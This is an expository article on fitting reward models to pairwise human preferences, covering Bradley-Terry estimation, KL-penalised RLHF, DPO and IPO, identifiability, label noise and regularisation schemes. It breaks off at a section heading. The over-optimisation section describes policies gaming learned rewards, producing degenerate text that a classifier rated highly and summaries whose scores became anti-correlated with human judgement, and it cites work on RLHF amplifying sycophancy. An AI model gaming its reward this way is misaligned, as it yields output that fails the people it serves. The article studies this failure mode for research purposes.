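# Regularised estimation of reward models from pairwise human preferences

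## Reward models and the comparisons they are fitted to

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgement is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. Fitting scores to these labels is a fairly old statistical estimation problem. The labels are limited in number and some are wrong, so the scores that fit them best are not always the ones that best describe what people want. Regularised estimation modifies the fit to try to reduce this mismatch, most often by penalising extreme or poorly supported scores.

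### Why people compare responses

Instead of comparing outputs, people can score each one directly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* but abandoned them. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to rescale each person's ratings before combining them. When many scores fell on the same few values, such as 7 and 8, a labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output. At best, a rating carries more information than a comparison, but comparisons were almost as useful in experiments on synthetic tasks.

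In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human preferences to train software agents to play video games and control simulated robots. Labellers compared two clips of one to two seconds each, typically answering within five seconds. They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a preference each way, or say that the clips were not comparable, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

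Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing responses is also easier than writing an exemplary one. They reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and recommends checking a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's response, and the label records only that preference. Many other pairs are needed to estimate whether the correct name, the caveat or the length influenced the choice, and by how much.

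### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and D = r(chosen) - r(rejected) for the margin. The model then says:

probability of preferring the chosen response = s(D), where s(D) = 1/(1 + e^(-D))

The function s is the logistic function, so a margin of 0 means that a person is equally likely to prefer either response. A margin of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, that the person prefers the response with the higher reward.

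The maximum likelihood estimate is the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. It minimises the average of the loss -log s(D) over all pairs. For a single pair, the loss is 0.223 at a margin of 1.386, 0.693 at a margin of 0, and 1.609 at a margin of -1.386, where the scores put the two responses in the wrong order. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 1 - s(D), which is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in these three cases. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the current scores get wrong and very little to pairs that they already predict with confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as implicit hard-example mining. A pair with a reversed label looks the same as a hard example, so it is weighted in the same way.

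The model's predictions depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so researchers fix the level by convention. For instance, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

A more questionable property of the model is that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by four to one, and B to C by four to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by sixteen to one, or 94% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this requirement in 1955. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out another derivation, in which a person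 perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of each choice is exactly logistic. Normal errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, and the two models usually fit data almost equally well. The exact curve seems to matter less than the assumption behind both derivations that one scale of reward accounts for everybody's choices.

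The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his work on paired comparisons in 1927, and Ernst Zermelo formulated what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Arpad Elo's chess ratings are closely related. Christiano and colleagues brought the model into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, with a neural network as the reward function, and explained their rewards by analogy with Elo points. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with labellers choosing the best of four responses. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairwise comparisons in 2020. The loss has hardly changed since, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) and *CharacterFlywheel*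 (2026), which describes a chat system in production, both use it unchanged.

### The network

The network that computes r usually begins as a pretrained language model. Developers remove its last layer, which converts the internal representation into probabilities for the next word, and add a linear layer with a single output. The reward is then r(x, y) = w · phi(x, y), where phi(x, y) is the list of numbers that the network computes for the prompt and response together, typically at the final token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. Liu and colleagues give that length as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

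If developers trained only w, the fit would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences phi(chosen) - phi(rejected), and the classical theory of that method would apply directly. In practice they usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights, and results for the linear case are useful but not guaranteed to hold. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters; those in *CharacterFlywheel* start from Llama 3.1 70B. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by only about 1.8%.

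### From the reward to a language model

The next step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Developers want responses that score well, but they do not simply maximise the score. They subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started from:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus beta × KL(pi, pi0)

Here pi is the policy, pi0 is the starting model and beta sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(pi(y|x)/pi0(y|x)) over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model would rarely give. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises the objective by sampling responses from the policy,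 scoring them and making the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The policy ended up producing strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average.

If the policy could take any form at all, the best one under the KL penalty would have a simple formula:

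pi(y|x) = pi0(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of its reward over beta, then divides by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 1.386, the best policy with beta at 1 is four times as likely to produce the higher-reward response. With beta at 0.1, it is four to the power of ten, or about a million, times as likely to do so.

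The reward and beta enter this formula only as the ratio r/beta, so doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. A penalty that only halved every reward margin would therefore have the same effect on the best policy as doubling beta, which a developer could do directly. A penalty on the reward can offer something new only if it changes the margins relative to one another, by shrinking doubtful margins more than well-supported ones or by reversing some of them. An experiment that adds such a penalty and leaves beta alone may be changing both the relative margins and their overall scale.

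Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = beta × log(pi(y|x)/pi0(y|x)) + beta × log Z(x). The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the margin:

D = beta × [log(pi(chosen)/pi0(chosen)) - log(pi(rejected)/pi0(rejected))]

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this D into the loss -log s(D) and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without sampling from the policy during training. The fit is still a maximum likelihood estimate of a Bradley-Terry model, with the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities, so the difficulties of estimating rewards remain, though they may be harder to see. With beta at 0.1, a margin D of 1.386 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one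 to be about a million times higher under the policy than under the starting model.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training a policy so far on an estimated reward that the estimate keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues gave examples from a policy trained to summarise posts. The human-written summary of one post was a plain sentence about a 28-year-old in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to an abusive plea for help. Its summaries of quite different posts followed almost the same template. As the researchers optimised the policy further against the reward model, the model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences.

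Measuring overoptimisation with human labels is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of true human preference. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to those labels, then optimised against the smaller models. With best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, the gold score followed the curve d(a - b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a different shape but also rose and then fell. The KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance, although the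 researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty coefficient beta limits the damage from a bad reward estimate but does not improve the estimate.

More comparisons improve a reward model, but at a decreasing rate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The square root of the logarithm rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data, which is a good reason to try to get more out of existing comparisons.

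*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods also overoptimize, following the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward.

### Label noise

Label noise means labels that differ from the preference a developer wants the reward model to capture. For example, a hurried labeller might click on "Jacob Zuma" by mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone in a wrong answer. Many labels now come from language models acting as judges, which make their own errors.

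Agreement between labellers gives a rough idea of how noisy the data are. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose among four responses, so chance agreement would be 25%. Two of the paper's authors picked the same response about 60% of the time, and two hired labellers did so 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

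Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split the annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. The even split may have involved no mistakes, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts one when the margin between the two rewards is zero. Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model with no mistakes added, and 33.6% of them still favoured the response with the lower gold reward. The model cannot account for errors that occur at the same rate however large the margin. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by treating a fixed share of answers as random.

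### Regularisation

A regulariser, or penalty, is a term in the fitting loss that increases the loss for some reward functions regardless of the labels. If one person has compared one pair once, the loss -log s(D) keeps falling as the margin D grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Adding a penalty of lambda × D², with the penalty weight lambda set to 0.1, puts the minimum at a margin of 1.18, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 76%. If ten people compare the pair and all agree, their ten losses are summed against the same penalty, and the best margin rises to 2.82, or 94%.

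This pull towards zero, called shrinkage, keeps a single label from producing an enormous reward difference, which the policy would then exponentiate. But if almost everyone would prefer that response, 76% is too low.

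## Writing the likelihood and checking what the data can determine

The Bradley-Terry fit is easiest to study in the case where it is an ordinary logistic regression, with only the last layer's weights w to train. Write z for a pair's feature difference, phi(chosen) - phi(rejected), so that the margin is D = w · z. The loss to minimise over w is then

L(w) = average over pairs of log(1 + exp(-w · z))

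which is just -log s(D) written out. The regression has no intercept, but a developer who suspects that labellers favour the response on the left can add one by taking z as left minus right in every row and recording which side won. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, handle home advantage in football this way.

Each pair's training weight of 1 - s(D) comes from the derivative of the logistic function, s(D)(1 - s(D)). The derivative of -log s(D) is therefore -s(D)(1 - s(D))/s(D) = -(1 - s(D)). By the chain rule, each pair contributes -(1 - s(D)) × z to the gradient. A training step on the pair moves w in the direction of z by an amount proportional to 1 - s(D), the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite label. When developers train the whole network, the gradient of r(chosen) - r(rejected) with respect to all the parameters replaces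 z, and the factor 1 - s(D) stays the same.

The second derivative with respect to D is s(D)(1 - s(D)). It is always positive, so the loss is convex in w and any local minimum is global. The second derivative is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.16 at 1.386 and 0.0066 at 5. It measures how much information a comparison gives about the size of its margin. A comparison between two equally good responses gives about 38 times as much of this information as one at a margin of 5, so comparisons are a poor way to find out how much better a clearly better response is.

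Some labellers rank K responses instead of choosing between two. The usual likelihood for such rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), then the best of the remainder, and so on. When OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT (2022), it instead split each ranking into its K(K - 1)/2 pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that both methods converge to the right weights when the model holds, but that the full ranking likelihood has smaller variance in large samples.

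### What comparisons cannot determine

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves it unchanged. The overall level of those rewards is therefore not identifiable, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about tax and a score of 1 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. The constant does not change the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because Z(x) absorbs it, but it matters when comparing scores across prompts, for instance to find the prompts on which a model does badly.

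The same problem affects the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify only those directions of w that change a difference between rewards. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the first weight never enters the loss and could take any value. Researchers settle such cases by convention. Varin and Firth set one item's strength to zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero.

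Responses to the same prompt can also lack a common scale. Suppose that labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 7 to the rewards of both C and D leaves the reward differences within each pair unchanged, so the data cannot determine whether C is better than A. If each response is drawn as a point and each comparison as a line, the data determine all the reward differences only when every point is connected to every other, directly or through other points.

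Preference datasets for language models often have a single pair per prompt. If every response had its own free reward, such a dataset would determine only the margin between the two responses to each prompt. Anything more the data can determine comes from features that responses to different prompts share. With 4,096 features, 1,000 pairs leave at least 3,096 directions of w undetermined, whatever the labels are.

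In practice, coverage is a matter of degree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of it called connectivity. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, they divide the average squared difference between the functions' margins on the training pairs by how much the functions differ on the responses of interest. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. It is zero if two functions can have the same margins on every training pair and still differ on the responses of interest.

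Pukdee and colleagues computed this for four public datasets. For each one, they trained a linear layer on frozen features from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 pairs. They then tested all four reward models on responses from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. A stronger reward model labelled the responses.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to test data (× 10^-4) | Test accuracy |
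|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which probably explains their weak connection to the test data. There are only four datasets, and the least connected one did slightly better than HH-RLHF, so connectivity looks more useful as a warning than as a predictor. A margin of 11, read as log-odds, means odds of about 60,000 to one, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 82%.

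### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and eight prefer A. The total loss is -8 log s(D) - 2 log s(-D), where D is the reward of A minus that of B. Its derivative is 10 s(D) - 8, which is zero when s(D) = 0.8, so the maximum likelihood estimate of D is log 4 = 1.386. If all ten prefer A, the derivative is -10(1 - s(D)), which is negative at every finite D, so the estimate is infinite, as it is with a single label.

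With more responses, the estimate for any response that wins or loses all of its comparisons diverges, as Varin and Firth note. The same happens when one group of responses wins every comparison against another, because raising all of the winning group's rewards together always lowers the loss. For a linear reward, the general condition is separation, which means that some w gives a margin of at least zero on every pair and more than zero on at least one. Scaling up that w, or repeatedly adding it to any other candidate, then keeps lowering the loss.

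Reward models are nearly always in this position. When each pair has one label, the observed preference is 100% for every pair, and a sufficiently flexible network can match it. A linear layer with 4,096 weights can give up to 4,096 pairs positive margins, whatever their labels, if the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent. A network with billions of trainable parameters can do the same for far larger datasets. However, no reward function can match contradictory labels, such as opposite labels on the same pair or a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The margins around a cycle must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

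More labels on each pair would remove most of these infinite estimates, but not all, since some preferences may be unanimous. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimiser of the loss with unlimited data as the log-odds of the true preference, which are infinite if everyone prefers the same response.

The margin stays finite in any actual training run. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so the margin increases roughly with the logarithm of training time. If a single margin D starts at 0 and grows at a rate of 1 - s(D), it reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million. The final margin therefore depends on when the developer stopped training and is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer the response.

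Large margins also lead to poor predictions. Varin and Firth simulated tournaments with 20 to 60 items and fitted strengths to part of each tournament. With 20 items and a small training set, maximum likelihood predicted the remaining results worse than a forecast that ignored which items were competing and always gave the first-listed one a 58% chance of winning. The smallest training sets in their main results had about eight comparisons per item. With four per item, maximum likelihood did so badly that they left it off the chart. Adding a ridge penalty on the squared strengths improved predictions throughout. A response in a preference dataset may have just one comparison, although a reward model can also use information from similar responses.

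### Why the KL penalty may not help

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty on the policy does not limit the harm from an infinite reward difference. Under the best policy, the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one are their odds under the starting model multiplied by exp(-D/beta), where D is the reward difference and beta is the strength of the penalty. If D is infinite, this factor is zero for every beta, so the policy never produces the rejected response, however strong the penalty. This happens because the penalty for dropping a response is finite. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, dropping one adds a penalty of only beta × 0.693, which an infinite reward difference outweighs.

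This would be acceptable if the preference were certain, but with few labels it often only looks certain. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. The policy then rules out the other response, which one person in five would have chosen.

The argument assumes that the fit reaches its optimum and that the policy can take any form. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF avoids the problem because reward models are underfitted in practice, which keeps their margins finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental regularisation and is at greater risk.

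Finite margins offer less protection than this suggests. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 6.9 multiplies the odds by e^69, or about 10^30, which is effectively infinite. How often this happens depends on the scale of the rewards, beta and how far the policy training goes, so we cannot predict how a particular model will behave from this weakness in the objective alone.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the preference probability itself. In the notation used for DPO, its loss on a pair is proportional to (D - 1/2)², so the target margin is finite. With beta at 0.1, the optimum for a pair labelled once changes the odds by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

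*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the IPO loss controls too little, because it keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to its starting value but not the probabilities themselves. Both could fall together, with the lost probability going to responses that nobody has compared. Wills and colleagues make the same point about DPO.

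### How quickly the error shrinks

For linear rewards there is a fairly clean answer to how much data the fit needs. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With n pairs and d features, they prove that with probability at least 1 - delta,

average over the compared pairs of (estimated margin - true margin)² ≤ C × (d + log(1/delta)) / (gamma² × n)

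where C is a constant. The squared error is of order d/n, so doubling the data halves the bound. The constant gamma is the curvature of the logistic loss at the largest reward that the fit allows. If rewards lie between -1 and 1, 1/gamma² is about 26. If they lie between -5 and 5, it is about 22,600. The rate is informative, then, but the bound itself is usually too loose to tell a developer how many labels to buy.

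Zhu and colleagues search only among weights below a fixed size, so their "maximum likelihood" estimate is already constrained. The theorem therefore does not cover the infinite estimates described above.

The left-hand side also averages only over compared pairs, so a direction of w that no pair covers contributes nothing to it, and the error in that direction can be as large as the constraint permits. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. The loss of a policy that discounts poorly covered responses falls as one over the square root of n.

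In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to rewards that are smooth but nonlinear functions. They measure regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the estimate ranks highest, averaged over prompts. Without further assumptions, regret is at most a constant times the cube root of the squared error in the rewards. They improve this bound with a margin condition, which assumes that close calls are rare. The condition requires that the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given alternative with probability below 1/2 + t is at most a constant times t^(alpha/(1 - alpha)), where alpha lies between 0 and 1 and a larger alpha means clearer preferences. The exponent on the squared error then rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 - 2 alpha).

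Suppose more data cuts the squared error by a factor of 1,000. The bound on regret falls by a factor of 10 without the margin condition. Under the condition, it falls by a factor of 32 when alpha is 0.5, and the factor approaches 1,000 as alpha approaches 1. These factors hold for any estimator, because they depend only on how often an error of a given size changes which response ranks highest.

The theory is much less encouraging for the network itself. The main error term in Luo and colleagues' bound shrinks as n to the power -b/(k + 2b), where k is the number of inputs and b measures how smooth the true reward is. With 100 inputs and b = 2, a thousand times as much data reduces this term by only 12%, and the exponent for regret makes the improvement even smaller. Language models have thousands of features, so the bound cannot explain why reward models work as well as they do. Presumably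 the rewards that matter have a simpler structure than smoothness alone implies.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of clear preferences in simulations with 16 items. They replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ordered the items more accurately, though the advantage narrowed as the number of comparisons grew. Clear preferences therefore help with ranking, but they also produce the one-sided labels that make the size of a margin hard to estimate. As a result, a reward model can order responses well and still estimate the gaps between them poorly.

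### What the fit recovers when Bradley-Terry is false

All of these bounds assume that some reward function generates the preferences. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show that if this assumption holds and every pair has some chance of being compared, the fit recovers a reward r for which exp(r) is proportional to an implicit preference distribution over responses. They also warn that a wrong assumption about how annotators choose can produce a badly tuned policy, and that a population with diverse viewpoints may be hard to learn from.

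Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. For any three responses, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under Bradley-Terry the sum is always zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. They call the average squared sum the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits.

Preferences can fail this test without being cyclic. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by four to one. The order is consistent, but passing the test would require odds of sixteen to one for A over C, and the log-odds around the triangle sum to 1.386 instead of zero. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to triangle-curl, because any network that gives each response a single score has the same restriction.

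The fit still converges, but the result depends on which pairs labellers compare. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss is proportional to an average of the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one, weighted by how often labellers compare each pair. In the example, people's preferences stay the same while the mix of comparisons changes. Equal numbers of comparisons give predictions of 72.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 87.5% for A over C. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the predictions become 67%, 67% and 80%. If labellers almost never compare A with C, they become 80%, 80% and 94%.

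The fit can even get the order wrong. Suppose that 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. Most people prefer A to each of the others, but with equal numbers of comparisons Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their total wins, so B comes first with 1.40 expected wins against 1.15 for A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a related example in which the fit ranks B above A although A is "deliberatively best". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) divides four responses into two groups and shows that the group favoured by a log-odds measure of the true preferences can have the lower average fitted reward.

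More data does not fix a failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption. In one of Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, increasing the comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. The rewards converged to the predicted target equally well in both cases.

Knowing how the response pairs were made allows a partial check of the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from a "good" distribution and a "bad" one. Pairs in which somebody edited the rejected response to produce the chosen one clearly break this condition. This is a reason to doubt the model for such pairs, though it could still hold because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

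### When pairwise losses beat pointwise ones

Sometimes each response already has a numerical rating, from a person or another model, and the developer can fit either the ratings or the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two using squared losses. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. For example, a rater might give low scores to every answer to a difficult question. A pointwise fit has to account for this term, which may distort the rest of the reward. Taking differences between ratings for the same prompt removes the term, so it helps here that differences cannot identify a constant added to every reward for a prompt.

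Taking differences can also discard useful information. If the prompt-only term is small and the data seldom include both a good and a bad response to the same prompt, absolute ratings still allow comparisons across prompts. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each, Lee and colleagues found that the pointwise fit had lower regret when there was no prompt-only term, and that the pairwise fit overtook it as the term grew.

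They then used both methods to train linear scorers on language model responses to 800 prompts, with ratings from three existing reward models, and tested how well the scorers selected responses to 200 other prompts. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, the pairwise fit had significantly lower regret than the pointwise fit for all three sets of ratings. At 512 responses per prompt, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few human preference datasets have nearly that many responses per prompt, so the result applies mainly to ratings that a model can produce in large numbers. Lee and colleagues leave the theory for the logistic loss open, but in a separate experiment on mathematical reasoning, a version trained on binary preferences was also more accurate than the pointwise fit.

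## Choosing between a penalty, a constraint and a noise budget

When all the labels on a pair agree, they give no finite estimate of the margin on their own, so a developer who wants one has to add outside information. The three standard ways to do this each combine the loss L with a measure R of the reward function's size, such as the sum of its squared rewards. Lorenz and Worliczek (2012) compare them in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* as Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov regularisation.

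| Form | Minimise | Subject to | What the developer has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov (penalty) | L + lambda × R | no limit | lambda, the price of size in units of loss |
| Ivanov (constraint) | L | R at most a bound | the largest plausible size |
| Morozov (noise budget) | R | L at most a budget | how badly the true rewards would fit the labels |

Choosing an Ivanov bound requires some knowledge of the true rewards. A developer who is confident that no response would win more than 95% of people's votes against another can limit every margin to log 19, or about 2.94. A Morozov budget depends on how noisy the labels are, which takes separate evidence to establish, such as repeated labels. If 80% of people preferred the better response in every pair, even the true rewards would have an average loss of about 0.50, so a model with a training loss near zero would be fitting noise.

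The penalty weight lambda is harder to choose directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a coefficient like this has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs two quantities in different units against each other. Penalties are still the usual choice, mainly for convenience. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2015), in *Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov regularization for support vector machine learning*, recount that Vladimir Vapnik's theory of learning leads naturally to a constraint on size, but that he recommended a penalty because the resulting problem was easier to solve. Zhu and colleagues' theorem on linear rewards uses the Ivanov form, since it allows only weights below a fixed size.

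### Ten wins in ten

Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and all ten choose A. If D is A's margin over B, the summed loss is 10 log(1 + e^(-D)). With a penalty of (lambda/2) × D², the derivative of the total is zero when

10 × (1 - s(D)) = lambda × D

The left side is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, and the right side is the rate at which the penalty rises. With lambda at 1, the two rates are equal at D = 1.634, which predicts that 83.7% of people prefer A. With lambda at 0.1, they are equal at D = 3.36, which predicts 96.6%.

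A constraint or a noise budget can give the same answers as a penalty. If D may be at most 1.634, the best margin is 1.634, because the loss keeps falling as D rises to that bound. The average loss per comparison at D = 1.634 is 0.178, so a noise budget of 0.178 also gives 1.634, as the smallest margin that keeps the average loss within the budget. For the weaker penalty, the matching bound is 3.36 and the matching budget is 0.034.

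The value of lambda depends on conventions that differ between authors and software packages. Varin and Firth put a half in front of the squared penalty and some others do not, which makes the penalty twice as strong for the same lambda. Many programs average the loss over comparisons instead of summing it. In this example, a lambda of 1 on the summed loss is equivalent to a lambda of 0.1 on the average loss. A bound on the margin is the same under all these conventions.

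### The Lagrange multiplier

The link between the forms is the Lagrange multiplier, the price attached to a constraint. To minimise L(D) with D²/2 at most B, form the expression

L(D) + lambda × (D²/2 - B)

and look for a point where its derivative with respect to D is zero. The term with B is a constant, so this is the same equation as for the penalty. If the constraint binds, D²/2 equals B and the equation determines lambda. In the example, B = 1.334 and lambda = 10 × (1 - s(1.634))/1.634 = 1. Raising B by 0.1 lowers the summed loss by about 0.1, which is the sense in which lambda is a price. For the noise budget, the loss and the size trade places, and the multiplier on the summed loss is 1/lambda.

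Suppose a reward function minimises L + lambda × R for some positive lambda. No function of the same or smaller size R can have a lower loss L, because its total would then be lower too. The reward function therefore also solves the constrained problem whose bound is its own size. The same argument, with loss and size exchanged, shows that it solves the noise-budget problem whose bound is its own loss. Lorenz and Worliczek prove this half of the equivalence without assuming that either L or R is convex.

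The other half, that every constrained solution has a matching lambda, requires further assumptions. If L and R are both convex, the graph of the lowest achievable loss against the bound on size is also convex, so at each point some straight line touches the curve and otherwise lies on or below it. The slope of that line is -lambda, and the penalised problem with that lambda has its minimum at that point. If the curve has a dent, no such line touches the points inside it, so those solutions have no matching lambda.

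Even in the convex case, the equivalence holds for one dataset at a time. The settings that agreed exactly when all ten people chose A give three different results if only eight do. With lambda at 1, the penalty gives a margin of 0.90. The bound of 1.634 has no effect, so the margin is the maximum likelihood estimate of 1.386. The budget of 0.178 cannot be met, because no margin has an average loss below 0.50.

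A developer has to fix the setting before knowing which value would make the forms give the same answer, so the choice of form affects the answer in practice. *Regularization of Ill-Posed Problems with Non-Negative Solutions* (Clason, Kaltenbacher and Resmerita, 2018) makes the same observation about Tikhonov, Morozov and Ivanov methods in general. A penalty shrinks every estimate a little, while a constraint doesn't change estimates that already satisfy it.

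A constraint can also be combined with a noise budget. Kaltenbacher and Klassen (2018), in *On convergence and convergence rates for Ivanov and Morozov regularization*, study a rule for cases where the noise level is known but the size of the true solution is not. The rule sets the bound to the smallest value at which the constrained fit meets the noise budget. In the ten-wins example, a budget of 0.178 would give a bound of 1.634.

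### Where the equivalence fails

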